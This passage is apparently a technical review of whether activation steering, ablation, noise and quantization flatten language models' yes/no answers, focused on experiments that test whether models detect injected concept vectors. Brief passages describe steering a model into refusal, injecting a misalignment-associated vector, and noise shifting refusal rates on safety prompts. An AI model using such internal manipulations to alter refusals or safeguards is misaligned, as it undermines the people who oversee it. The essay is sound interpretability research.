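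As a simplified example, suppose the logits are 6 for "maintain", 0 for "maintains" and 3 for "to", and each unit of steering lowers the first by 1 and raises the second by 1. At the start, "to" has a probability of 4.7 percent. After three units, all three logits are 3, so each word has a probability of one third. After six units, "maintains" has a logit of 6, "maintain" has a logit of 0, and "to" is back at 4.7 percent. The logit for "to" stayed at 3 throughout, and its probability rose temporarily because "maintain" fell before "maintains" had risen enough to replace it. Similarly, if a researcher steers a model from a firm "No" to a firm "Yes", the model will look undecided at some strength in between, and may be more likely to output something else.

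Park and colleagues propose "dual steering" to limit the leak. The method averages the tokens' unembedding vectors, weighting each by the probability the model gives that token. It then adds the probe direction to this average, rather than to the model's own vector, and looks for a model vector that would produce the new average.

Park and colleagues prove that, among all vectors with the same probe reading, dual steering leads to the one that changes the output distribution least, if such a vector exists. They measure this change by KL divergence, which is how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If the concept also only divides probability within pairs such as "maintain" and "maintains", in the same proportion for every pair, this vector changes everything else as little as possible too. The theorem requires the probe reading to determine the concept's probability everywhere,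 which they call stringent.

In their tests, dual steering preserved unrelated probabilities better than ordinary steering, even though real probes may not meet that requirement. Ordinary steering sometimes did well too, typically when the total probability on the paired words stayed about the same. Dual steering can still cause some flattening, because the practical version of the method may first have to raise a model's entropy slightly when the model is nearly certain of a few tokens. All of this concerns the last vector before the softmax, whereas researchers often steer at intermediate layers.

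### Small disturbances often change almost nothing

These mechanisms only matter if a disturbance reaches the output, and often it doesn't. Heimersheim and Mendel's *Interim research report* (2024) describes an experiment that rotated activations from an early layer of GPT-2 Small toward random directions without changing their length. The output hardly changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. A 40-degree rotation is equivalent to adding a perpendicular disturbance with an *r* of 0.84 and then rescaling. Without correction, it should shrink logit differences by about 23 percent, so the later layers must have undone most of it.

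Researchers call these insensitive areas activation plateaus. Heimersheim found no plateaus around randomly generated activations, and *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found none around artificial activations built from interpretable features. The model seems to be less sensitive to disturbances around the kinds of activation that real text produces.

*Activation plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) found that plateaus in GPT-2 Large became flatter as the number of layers between the disturbance and the measurement grew. This suggests that a disturbance near the end of a model is more likely to affect the output, because fewer layers are left to correct it. Freezing the outputs of the feed-forward parts removed the plateaus, while freezing those of the attention parts had little effect. The plateaus also remained in a version of the model without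 layer normalization.

Hahami and colleagues' concept injections don't necessarily contradict this, even though they raised the "Yes" logit most at the first layer. The residual stream vector tends to grow longer with depth, so if the injected vectors had the same length at every layer, they would have been largest relative to it at the first layer.

The direction of a disturbance matters as well as its size. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, found plateaus in six newer models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. By one measure, the most sensitive directions had about 70 times the effect of the least sensitive. The models were also more sensitive to directions for single concepts, such as gender or wealth, than to mixtures of two. This difference was small, as their typical result implies that a researcher would have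 to push an even mixture only about 5 percent further to get off the plateau. They interpret the difference as a sign that models correct noise while preserving meaningful signals, but allow that plateaus could reflect a more general robustness.

In *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, King, Fedorenko and Hosseini (2026) made small changes to single activations in two older models, GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, and measured the effect on entropy directly. They also measured how sharply the sequence of activations turned from one token to the next. When a change lay along the path the text's activations were already taking, its effect on the sharpness of the turn helped predict its effect on entropy. They found no such relationship for random directions. Random changes could still have raised entropy in some other way, but the result counts against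 the idea that only the size of a small disturbance matters.

### Large disturbances can leave a model confident

Beyond the edge of a plateau, a model may switch to another answer instead of becoming undecided. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took pairs of prompts such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence with "in" in place of "very". The most likely next word was "quiet" for the first and "a" for the second. They gradually moved the activation from one prompt's value to the other's. For most of the way, the output stayed close to that of one prompt or the other, and it changed sharply between the two.

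The jumps were sharper in larger models and after more training, while untrained models changed almost evenly along the way. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma. Where the pattern holds, only a narrow range of disturbances would make a model give two answers similar probabilities.

Steering can use these jumps. Finlayson and colleagues call the stable regions basins, because later layers pull nearby activations into them. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, they moved the activation at the first token of a reply into a basin associated with refusals, and the model refused to explain why the sky is blue. In another test, they added the average difference between Chinese and English activations to Llama 3.1 8B as it read English text. The model's top choice for the next token was then Chinese 59 percent of the time and clearly non-Chinese 17 percent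 of the time. In the remaining cases it was a token such as punctuation. When they chose the strength separately for each activation, so that it landed in the Chinese basin, the Chinese share rose to 69 percent and the clearly non-Chinese share fell to about 11 percent.

Under the rescaling formula, a large disturbance can make the model either uncertain or confident. As *r* grows, the final vector comes to consist mostly of the disturbance, so the logits depend mainly on the disturbance's direction. If the unembedding maps that direction to nearly zero, all the logits shrink and the model becomes uncertain. If the disturbance strongly raises the logits of a few tokens, the model becomes confident about those tokens, whether or not they make sense as an answer.

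Averaging over many prompts can make such switches look like flattening. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of answering "Yes" to each of 100 prompts, and an intervention switches 30 of them to 99 percent. The average chance of "Yes" rises from 1 to about 30 percent. This looks like a drift toward even odds, but the model is as certain as before on every prompt.

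## Do steering vectors flatten answers in practice?

Steering vectors flatten yes-or-no answers in some language models. In others, they push answers in one direction or affect only certain kinds of question. Most of the evidence comes from the dispute about introspection, specifically whether models detect the concept vectors that researchers inject. When asked whether they do, models normally answer "No" with great confidence. A "Yes" could therefore mean that the model detected the vector, or only that the vector made it less confident in "No".

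### The original experiment

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) told several of Anthropic's Claude models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into their activations and would do so on half of the trials. On each trial, Lindsey then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. To make a vector for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's activations on "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for 100 other words. Lindsey began injecting the vector just before the question and continued while the model answered.

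A trial counted as a success if the model gave a coherent answer, claimed to detect a thought before mentioning the word, and then named the right concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, succeeded on about 20 percent of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the standard Claude models claimed to detect anything.

That absence of false positives shows that the models weren't guessing, but it is little evidence about flattening, because no vectors were injected in those trials. To test for flattening, a researcher has to inject the same vectors and ask about something else. Lindsey did this to check whether the vectors had "an overall effect of decreasing the model's confidence in its responses". The control used 20 questions whose correct answer is "No", such as whether Australia is larger than Asia and whether the model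 gets tired. The injections didn't make "Yes" answers more frequent.

This control is useful but has two gaps. As described earlier, counting answers can miss a "No" that weakens without changing to "Yes". Also, every correct answer was "No", so even if the answers had changed, the control couldn't have distinguished a push toward "Yes" from a general loss of confidence.

Even when the model names the right concept, flattening could still have produced the "Yes". The vector was still active while the model wrote, and steering toward bread makes a model more likely to write "bread", so the vector could also have produced the word.

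Other results from the study are mixed. Random vectors had to be as long as a concept vector at strength 8 before the model reported anything, and even then it did so in only 9 of 100 trials. Concept vectors worked best at strengths 2 and 4, so the size of the disturbance isn't the only thing that matters. But when Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, injection raised the share of "Yes" answers from 20 to 42 percent, and just 2 of the 50 answers suggested any awareness of the injected concept. Flattening could explain this rise toward 50 percent, but so could a push toward "Yes" or a vague but real detection.

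### Control questions that move too

Godet's *Introspection or confusion?* repeated a simplified version of the experiment on open models, measuring the logit difference between "Yes" and "No" instead of counting answers. The steering vector was the difference between "HI! HOW ARE YOU?" and the same greeting in ordinary letters. In Mistral-Small, the logit differences for detecting a thought and for believing that 1+1=3 rose together as the steering grew stronger, and they also showed the same pattern when Godet varied the layer. Smaller Qwen and Llama models, some with no more than a billion parameters, behaved similarly, and random vectors had a similar effect.

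Godet's explanation is that the logit difference is around zero on average, so a strongly negative one will tend to rise when something disturbs the model. This is regression toward neutral, but the plots would look the same if the vector favored "Yes", since the model starts at "No" on both questions.

The overlap also isn't universal. A commenter on the post ran the test on Gemma 2 models with 9 and 27 billion parameters, using vectors for single words. The two curves rose together for "water", but for "sandwich" the answer to the detection question moved to "Yes" at strengths that left the control answer at "No". Clear separations were more common in the larger model. These are individual examples, not a systematic count, but they suggest that results from one vector and one control question can't be generalized to a whole model.

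Hahami and colleagues compared how far injections shifted the answers to detection and control questions more systematically, testing Llama-3.1-8B at 40 combinations of layer and strength. The two shifts had a correlation of 0.999 and differed by an average of a hundredth of a logit. A researcher who looked only at the detection question would have credited the model with up to 97 percent accuracy.

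In this model and setup, a "Yes" therefore carries no information about detection. It is still unclear why the answers moved. Proportional shrinkage would shift both kinds of question equally only if they started from about the same logit difference, whereas a constant push would shift them equally from any starting point. The slightly firmer "No" after injections at later layers is also hard to explain by shrinkage. A push whose direction depends on the layer seems to fit better, but only questions that start at "Yes" could settle which explanation is right.

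### Fourteen models

Sridharan's *Introspection or entropy?* covers more models and includes such questions. It tests 14 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families, with 50 concepts, seven layers spread through each model and five steering strengths. For each injection, Sridharan measured how far the logit difference moved on the detection question and subtracted how far it moved on factual questions such as whether the Earth is flat. A positive result means the logit difference moved further toward "Yes" on the detection question than on the factual ones.

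Averaged over all models, this detection advantage was 0.013 logits, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.138 to 0.163. The average is close to zero because large effects in opposite directions cancel out. The advantage was 4.14 logits in Qwen-1.7B and 3.27 in Llama-3B, but −2.79 in OLMo-7B and −2.83 in Qwen-32B. The average therefore does not show that injection affects both kinds of question equally in a typical model.

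A large advantage in either direction also doesn't show whether a model can introspect. Suppose a model's logit difference starts at −2 on the detection question and −9 on the factual ones, and injection shrinks every logit difference by 40 percent. The detection question rises by 0.8 and the factual ones by 3.6, so the advantage is −2.8. If the starting points were swapped, the advantage would be +2.8, even though the injection would still shrink every logit difference by 40 percent.

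Sridharan's plot of each question's average shift against its logit difference without injection is more informative because it takes starting points into account. Questions that started with a strong "No" moved up the most, and those that started near zero moved less. Shrinkage predicts this pattern, but a constant push toward "Yes" does not.

### Turning the questions around

Sridharan then reversed the questions so that the expected answer was "Yes". "Is the Earth flat?" became "Is the Earth round?", and the detection question became whether this was a control trial with no injection. The three explanations predict different movements:

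| Explanation | Did you detect a thought? | Is the Earth flat? | Is the Earth round? | Was this a control trial? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push toward "Yes" | Toward "Yes" | Toward "Yes" | Toward "Yes" | Toward "Yes" |
| Flattening | Toward "Yes" | Toward "Yes" | Toward "No" | Toward "No", if it started at "Yes" |
| Detection only | Toward "Yes" | No change | No change | Toward "No" |

The results varied by model. In Qwen-8B and Gemma-27B, answers to the obvious factual questions moved strongly toward "No", as expected from flattening. Qwen-235B moved toward "No" on both reversed questions. Its answer about the control trial could have been mistaken for introspection if its answers to the factual questions hadn't moved the same way. Gemma-1B moved toward "Yes" on both reversed questions, which looks like a general push toward that answer.

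Two models fit none of the rows. Qwen-14B moved toward "No" on the factual questions but strongly toward "Yes" on the control-trial question, so injecting a thought made it more likely to say that nothing had been injected. Mistral-123B moved toward "Yes" on the factual questions and toward "No" on the control-trial question.

Sridharan argues that most of these irregularities disappear when each question is plotted by its starting point, because large logit differences of either sign tend to shrink. The control-trial question may also have confused some models, which would make its starting point unpredictable. This plausibly explains the overall trend but is less convincing for Mistral-123B. A model of that size presumably started with a firm "Yes" on whether the Earth is round, so a further move toward "Yes" is a move away from zero. Flattening seems to be a common effect of these injections,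 mixed with other effects that vary by model and question.

Sridharan also points out that the evidence concerns only the gap between two words. If steering flattens answers in general, it should also raise the entropy of the whole output distribution and soften answers to multiple-choice questions. The experiments didn't test either effect.

### Asking about the wrong concept

Another of Sridharan's tests named a concept in the question, asking, for instance, whether the model detected an injected thought about oceans. The injected vector was for oceans in some trials and for a very different concept, such as masquerades, in others. A model that could tell what was in its activations should have said "Yes" more readily when the vector matched the named concept. None of the 14 models showed a statistically significant difference.

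This is good evidence that these models weren't recognizing the concept in this setup. It is weaker evidence for flattening, because a model might detect that something is wrong without identifying the concept.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald argue that models can detect that a concept was injected, often without identifying it. They repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. The experiment injects a concept's vector into a model and asks whether the model detects a thought. Counting only coherent answers, Qwen reported a thought in up to 54 percent of trials and Llama in up to 32 percent, depending on the layer. Neither did so without an injection. When Qwen named the wrong concept, its guess was "apple" 75 percent of the time, regardless of which concept was injected. Correct guesses tended to appear later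 in the reply than wrong ones, which suggests that the model hadn't yet identified the concept when it said "Yes".

Flattening would also produce a "Yes" that doesn't depend on the concept, so we again need to check whether other answers changed. Lederman and Mahowald asked 20 factual and personal questions under steering, 750 times each. Qwen answered "No" to 18 of them without steering, and with steering it answered "Yes" less than 3 percent of the time on 17 of those. The exception was the question of whether the model has a special interest in fruits, which it answered "Yes" 23 percent of the time.

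They also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final unembedding step to an earlier layer to show which words already score highest at that layer. On the control questions, steering mostly lowered "Yes" relative to "No" or left it unchanged, though some injections raised it modestly in later layers. On the detection question, "Yes" rose greatly in the middle layers, even in trials where the model finally answered "No". Neither a general push toward "Yes" nor general flattening would produce this pattern.

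Without steering, Qwen wrongly answered "Yes" when asked whether it could remember previous conversations and whether household fires can destroy diamonds. With steering, it answered "Yes" only 54 and 52 percent of the time, respectively. Steering may have compressed these answers toward even odds, but Lederman and Mahowald asked each question only once without steering, so the answers may have been close to even from the start.

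Steering may push Qwen's 235-billion-parameter model toward "No" on factual questions, which would explain both these results and Sridharan's without any flattening. In one study steering moved obvious "Yes" answers toward "No", and in the other it often made "No" firmer on the way to the output. This is only a guess, because the two studies used different prompts and measured different things.

### A bias that depends on the question

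A bias toward "Yes" can also be limited to certain questions. Lederman and Mahowald asked the steered Qwen model whether a different model had received an injection. It had no evidence about this, yet at many layers it answered "Yes" about as often as when asked about itself. They then focused on the layers where the two rates differed most. Even at those layers, the steered model claimed to feel that it had hands 29 percent of the time at one setting.

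All of these prompts told the model that something odd would happen on half of the trials. That may have made its "No" less firm than it was for plain factual questions, so a smaller disturbance could overturn it. If so, the factual questions are poor controls, and the strange ones are better. Lederman and Mahowald still found more "Yes" answers about injected thoughts than about any of the strange scenarios at the layers they selected, and they take this excess as the evidence for introspection. The excess is suggestive, but part of it could come from differences in how plausible the claims sound.

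Small changes in wording matter a lot. An earlier version of their paper treated the gap in "Yes" rates between questions about the model itself and questions about another model as evidence of direct access to internal states. They later noticed that the prompt about the other model was much longer. When they wrote an equally long prompt about the model itself, its "Yes" rate fell to a similar level at early layers. With a short prompt about another model, the gap often persisted but was more fragile, and they now say they are less confident in their original interpretation.

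### Switching the steering off before the answer

Many of these problems arise because the vector is active while the model answers. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues avoided this by steering Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first exchange of a conversation, whose text was fixed in advance. They then switched the vector off and asked the model about it, so the vector could affect the answer only through what the model had stored about the earlier tokens. A reply to Sridharan's post cites this difference and objects that steering during the answer adds a lot of noise to the logits and can't separate recognizing a concept from being pushed to say it.

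With the basic prompt, injection raised the chance of "Yes" only from 0.2 to 0.3 percent. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues then added a document that explained how a model could access its earlier activations and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's study. With this document, injection produced the 39.9 percent chance of "Yes" discussed earlier, while the rate without injection rose by only 0.6 points. Filler text of the same length had only a minor effect with this wording of the question.

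Earlier calculations showed that neither a constant push nor proportional shrinkage fits the controls in this experiment. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also replaced the concept vectors with random vectors of the same length. Across 16 prompts, the random vectors raised the chance of "Yes" by an average of 0.24 points, compared with 21.1 for the concept vectors. So the vectors' length alone doesn't explain the effect, although models can be more sensitive to meaningful directions than to random ones.

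They also tested whether the model retained information about which concept they had injected. They gave it a numbered list of nine concepts, shuffled each time, and recorded the probability it assigned to each number. Mutual information measures how much these probabilities reveal about the injected concept, from 0 bits for no information to 3.17 bits for perfect identification. It was 0.61 bits with the basic prompt, 1.05 bits with the document, and 1.66 bits with the best of the 24 prompts.

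Flattening can't produce this information about the injected concept, because it weakens every preference alike. A tendency to say the injected word can't produce it either, since the answer was a number. But the figures come from layer 62 of 64, and the information dropped in the last layers, so they overstate how much of it would have reached the model's answer. With the document, the model picked "programming" 99.7 percent of the time when that was the concept, but it also picked "programming" in 43 percent of all its predictions and hardly ever picked cats or bread.

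More importantly, a trace of the concept can persist without the model detecting that it was injected. With the basic prompt, there were already 0.61 bits of information, though the chance of "Yes" barely changed. Lederman and Mahowald make this objection, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept it. Flattening could in principle have caused the "Yes" while a surviving trace produced the number.

Their results from larger models help test that possibility. For Qwen2.5-72B, they report 96.6 percent accuracy with one prompt, where accuracy is the average of the chance of "Yes" with an injection and the chance of "No" without one. For the average to be that high, the chance of "Yes" must have been at least 93 percent with an injection and at most 7 percent without one. Drift toward even odds could have raised the chance of "Yes" to 50 percent at most, so something else must have pushed the model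 toward "Yes", whether that was detection or a bias specific to this question.

The results for Llama-3.3-70B suggest the opposite. With no document, injection raised the chance of "Yes" by 50.5 points. With the document about introspection, the model answered "Yes" about 97 percent of the time without an injection, and accuracy fell to 37.9 percent. This implies that injection lowered the chance of "Yes" to about 73 percent. If the model were detecting injections, an injection wouldn't make it less likely to report one. Regression toward neutral predicts this movement toward the middle from both ends, but the effect seems limited to the introspection question, because answers to the control questions hardly changed.

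The same method can also raise "Yes" for reasons other than detection. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected a vector associated with broadly misaligned behavior, it raised "Yes" by an average of 2 points on introspection questions and by 16.6 points on the ambiguous control questions. Flattening has little effect when the odds are already near even, so a push toward "Yes" is the likelier cause.

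When Lederman and Mahowald stopped steering Qwen3-235B at the end of the question, the model still claimed to detect an injection at nearly the same rate. It named the correct concept much less often, at least when they had injected it at middle or late layers. This supports Sridharan's suspicion that continued steering supplies the word, but it suggests that noise during the answer wasn't the main source of the "Yes" in this model. However, the vector was still active while the model read the question, unlike in *Latent Introspection*.

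### Questions that flattening can't answer correctly

A better design keeps the disturbance the same and changes which answer is correct. Hahami and colleagues showed Llama-3.1-8B ten sentences, injected a vector into one of them and asked the model which one. They used each sentence as the target in turn, so a model that merely favored one number would be right 10 percent of the time. For injections at the third layer, the model was right up to 88 percent of the time. When they injected vectors of different strengths into two sentences, it identified the stronger one up to 83 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

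This is the same small model whose "Yes" answers gave no information about detection. Flattening would have moved both results toward chance, so the model's answers must have depended on where the injection was. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Godet later also found above-chance detection in a test that didn't rely on "Yes" or "No".

The ability is narrow and disappears when the injection comes at later layers. Its mechanism may also be simple. Hahami and colleagues found that all 32 attention heads in the layer after the injection shifted their attention most toward the altered sentence. If later layers turn that shift into a sentence number, the model can answer correctly without representing that someone changed its activations. Whether this counts as introspection depends on the definition, but the ability isn't an artifact of lost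 confidence.

Lindsey's study makes a similar comparison with Claude. The model read a sentence and was asked what word came to mind, but Lindsey replaced its reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that word, the model usually called it an accident. When Lindsey added a vector for bread while the model read the sentence, the model more often said the word was intentional. Vectors for other concepts didn't have this effect, and neither did the bread vector when it was added only during the later question.

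A general disturbance would not distinguish the matching concept from an unrelated one. The model seems to compare the word with its earlier activations, though this comparison could be quite basic. This is stronger evidence against flattening in Claude than the 20 percent success rate.

### Features that support "No"

Macar and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that produce the "Yes", working mainly with Gemma3-27B and 500 concepts. Using a tool that breaks the output of feed-forward layers into interpretable features, they found a group of features that promoted "No", which they called gates. The strongest gates were most active without steering and became less active as steering increased, whether the vector was positive or negative. Many features earlier in the model, each sensitive to particular kinds of vector, helped suppress the gates.

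Macar and colleagues tested whether the gates mattered by injecting a concept while holding the gates at their normal activity. The rate at which the model claimed to detect a thought fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. When they copied the gates' quieter activity into runs with no injection, the model claimed to detect a thought up to 25.1 percent of the time. Removing the features that most promoted "Yes" made no meaningful difference.

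In this model, steering produces a "Yes" largely by removing support for "No". Macar and colleagues interpret this as a circuit for detecting anomalies, with "No" as its default. But flattening could also work by weakening a default "No", and many of the gates respond to text around negative answers generally. If they also support "No" on unrelated questions, suppressing them would flatten those answers too. Holding the gates at normal activity while asking ordinary control questions would be a good test of this.

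Some of the evidence against a simple push toward "Yes" doesn't count against flattening. Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that the model often detected and injected the difference between them in both directions. In 23.3 percent of pairs, the model claimed to detect an injection for both directions. A single "Yes" direction could explain only one of those two claims, but flattening could explain both, because a disturbance can weaken a "No" whichever direction it takes.

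The effect of training is similarly ambiguous. The base version of Gemma, before it was made into a chat model, claimed to detect a thought in 42.3 percent of trials without an injection and in about the same share with one. The chat model had no false positives and responded to injections. In another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, this ability appeared after training on pairs of better and worse answers. Macar and colleagues conclude that the ability comes from this later training. But flattening would also become visible only after training had made the "No" firm, because an answer already near even odds has little room to flatten.

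Flattening explains the variation between concepts less well. At the same layer and strength, the model claimed detection in 97 percent of trials for "trees" and in none for "monuments". Macar and colleagues tested whether vector length explained such differences and ruled it out. The model's greater responsiveness to some directions fits a circuit that responds to particular anomalies, but it also fits a disturbance that does more damage in some directions than in others.

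### What is settled for which models

For Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small, a "Yes" produced with these vectors isn't evidence of detection, because answers to control questions shifted just as much. The experiments don't show whether flattening or a push toward "Yes" caused the shift. In Sridharan's 14 models, strong preferences generally weakened in both directions, so flattening is probably common when steering remains active during the answer. But the exceptions are large enough that it isn't safe to assume flattening in a particular model without testing questions it answers "Yes" before steering.

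General flattening is a poor explanation for the results from Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, because most of their control answers did not change. A bias limited to strange questions about the model's own state could still explain many of their reports. Drift toward even odds can't explain the firm "Yes" answers from Qwen2.5-72B with steering off. Under the same protocol, however, Llama-3.3-70B gave results that look like regression toward neutral.

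Flattening might still explain part of the original result for Claude. It does not easily explain the test with the replaced word, but the controls for the 20 percent success rate on injected thoughts only counted answers. Measuring logit differences on those control questions, and on some questions that Claude normally answers "Yes", would show how much of the 20 percent a loss of confidence could explain.

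## Do ablation, noise and quantization flatten answers too?

Ablation, noise and quantization can all flatten answers, but none of them does so reliably. The clearest cases come from deleting a model's last layers and from quantizing both its weights and activations to four bits. Some other ablations make a model more confident, and strong noise can break its answers altogether. Quantizing only the weights to four bits mostly changes answers that were already uncertain.

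### What ablation puts in a component's place

The value researchers substitute for an ablated component can itself do damage. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson distinguish between deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of whatever information the component carried about the prompt. Spoofing is harm from the replacement value, which may carry false information or contradict what other components carry.

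They tested GPT-2 Small on sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and Mary gives an apple to someone. The model should continue with "John". They compared several replacement values:

- Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero, which may be a value that later layers never met in training.
- Mean ablation uses the component's average over many prompts.
- Resample ablation uses its value on another prompt picked at random. If that prompt is about Anna and Paul, later layers receive information that points to the wrong person.
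- Counterfactual ablation uses its value on a matched prompt, here the same sentence with different names.
- Optimal ablation uses whichever constant does the least damage. Researchers find it by trial and adjustment, and *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts the search from the average and allows up to 1,000 steps.

Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all delete all the information a component carries about the prompt, so any damage beyond that of optimal ablation must come from spoofing. For the median component, optimal ablation did only 11 percent as much damage as zero ablation, 18 percent as much as resample ablation and 33 percent as much as mean ablation. Spoofing therefore caused at least two thirds of the damage from mean ablation and almost nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation. Counterfactual ablation did only slightly more damage than optimal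 ablation, but it needs a suitable matched prompt, which doesn't exist for every task.

These figures measure how far the model's predictions moved, not whether they became flatter. Optimal ablation might encourage flattening. Li and Janson suggest that the best constant could work by hedging between many possible prompts, and their measure of damage penalizes confident errors heavily. The least damaging replacement could therefore be one that makes the model's predictions less certain. If so, an answer that becomes flatter under optimal ablation wouldn't show that the original answer was insincere.

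### Ablation can raise or lower confidence

Later layers often make up for part of what an ablation removes. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer, another layer compensated. They also found that late feed-forward layers tend to lower the probability of the most likely token, so removing one of those layers could plausibly make the model more confident in its top answer.

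Some of the compensation comes from the final rescaling step. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) isolates this in Pythia-160M, a small research model, by ablating an attention head so close to the output that only rescaling could compensate for it. If an ablation shortens the final vector, rescaling stretches what is left, and the remaining logit differences grow. An added disturbance shrinks them instead, so the shrinkage formula for steering doesn't apply to ablation.

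*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that ablating the three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium changed entropy far more than it changed predictions. Stolfo and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small that suppressing such neurons can make answers more extreme.

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers or swapped neighboring ones, and the models kept 72 to 95 percent of their prediction accuracy. They describe the last layer as sharpening the distribution over next tokens, so deleting it would probably flatten the model's answers.

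Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, measured a similar flattening in Laya, a model with 28 layers and 421 million parameters that reads a text and a question and assigns a probability to each of several named options. When they deleted the top seven layers, the model's average confidence in its chosen option fell from 92 to 35 percent, but only 1 percent of its choices changed. Anyone looking only at the probabilities would have thought the model had lost most of its strong opinions.

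They also examined whether strong preferences lost more than weak ones. For each question, they took the log-probability of the option that the intact model preferred, minus that of its best rival, and fitted a line:

lead after = slope × lead before + offset

A slope below 1 means larger leads shrink more. With eight layers deleted, the slope was 0.11 and the offset was −0.18, so a lead of 6 would fall to about 0.5. This is very close to the shrinkage model. With four layers deleted, the slope was 1.00 and the offset was −1.31, so large and small leads fell by about the same amount.

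Other kinds of removal flattened the answers but also changed many of the choices. When Khan and Tiwari removed a quarter of the attention heads, the slope fell to 0.65 and 27 percent of the choices changed. Deleting six layers changed 21.4 percent of the choices in a similar model built on a different base, compared with 3.7 percent in Laya. The near-perfect flattening is thus a property of the top layers of Laya, which is not a chatbot.

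Similar evidence for chatbots is hard to find, partly because researchers tend to ablate where they expect an effect. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced a model's activations for its own answer with averages, to find where the model computes its stated confidence. The researchers used 200 trials with high stated confidence, because low ratings had little room to fall. That is reasonable for locating a computation, but when every rating starts high, a drop in confidence looks the same as a drift toward the middle of the scale. The averages came from equal numbers of high- and low-confidence trials, so the replacement activations may have encoded medium confidence.

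No published experiment seems to have ablated the same component of a chat model both on questions it answers with a firm "Yes" and on questions it answers with a firm "No", then compared how far each group of answers moves.

### How noise changes an answer

Activation noise is usually drawn anew for each token and each run. *Noise Steering for Controlled Text Generation* (2026), which uses noise to make generated stories more varied, adds it after a layer has finished writing to the residual stream. Weight noise is drawn once and changes the model itself, so the altered copy makes the same errors every time. Researchers can tell which errors were due to chance only by drawing new noise.

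Noise that favors no answer can still reduce the lead of a model's top choice. Suppose the top token has a logit of 5, 20 rivals each have a logit of 3, and we add independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every logit. The top token still averages 5, but the highest of the 20 rivals now averages about 4.9, so the average lead falls from 2 to about 0.1. With only one rival, the average lead would still be 2. So we should expect noise to weaken a choice among many words more than a choice between "Yes" and "No".

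Averaging over many noise draws can also make yes-or-no answers look less certain. If noise with a standard deviation of 2 is added to a logit difference of 2, the average probability of "Yes" falls from 88 to about 77 percent, even though the average logit difference hasn't changed. With the same noise, an answer that starts at 99.75 percent falls only to just under 99 percent. The averages move toward even odds, but moderately confident answers move most.

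*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) has the broadest data on how the size of a disturbance matters. It covers 802 altered copies of 19 open models, using nine kinds of alteration, including random weight noise, quantization and layer removal. The share of most likely next tokens that changed grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions, so four times the divergence meant about twice as many changed tokens. This makes sense for small disturbances, because the gap between two logits moves in proportion to the disturbance, while KL divergence grows with its square.

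Felicio also looked at the model's closest calls, where the top token led by less than 1 logit. In the typical altered copy, 50.4 percent of these leads shrank and the rest grew, almost exactly what symmetric noise would produce. Any steady pull toward even odds was too weak to see there. It would be hard to see in close calls anyway, because shrinking a lead of 0.5 logits by a tenth would move it by only 0.05, which ordinary noise could easily hide.

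Large amounts of noise can make a model produce broken text instead of neutral answers. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) examines Ouro models, which run the same layers several times before answering. Without noise, the standard versions refused about 70 percent of safety prompts. With fairly strong activation noise, 63 to 73 percent of their answers became broken text. Counting refusals alone would miss this and suggest that noise had weakened the models' tendency to refuse.

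The "Thinking" versions of these models instead refused more often than before. They stopped reasoning and began with a one-line refusal. Perhaps these versions default to a short refusal when they can't reason properly. Because similar noise raised refusal rates in some models and lowered them in related ones, a change in refusals under noise is weak evidence about what a model was inclined to do beforehand.

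Studies that report entropy under noise often mean something other than the model's uncertainty in a single run. *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection* (2025) adds noise to feed-forward activations in layers 20 to 32, samples several answers and calculates how much they differ. It uses the same noise in each of these layers because independent noise might partly cancel out. The method is useful for spotting questions where a model is guessing. But different answers across runs don't mean that the model was unsure in any one run, since each draw of noise could make it confident about a different answer.

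There seems to be no direct test that adds noise to a current chat model and compares entropy for strong preferences on both sides of a neutral point.

### Rounding errors are not random

Rounding errors stay the same from run to run, and the errors they cause in the output also follow a pattern. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, compared 3- and 4-bit methods on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Across 50 pairs of methods, the sizes of the errors on the same texts had an average correlation of 0.82. Different methods therefore tended to have trouble with the same texts, which would not happen if the errors were pure chance.

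When researchers use quantization as a disturbance, different rounding methods are likely to damage the same prompts, so repeating an experiment with another method is not like drawing fresh noise. If a behavior fades under both methods, the second result is less of an independent confirmation than it seems.

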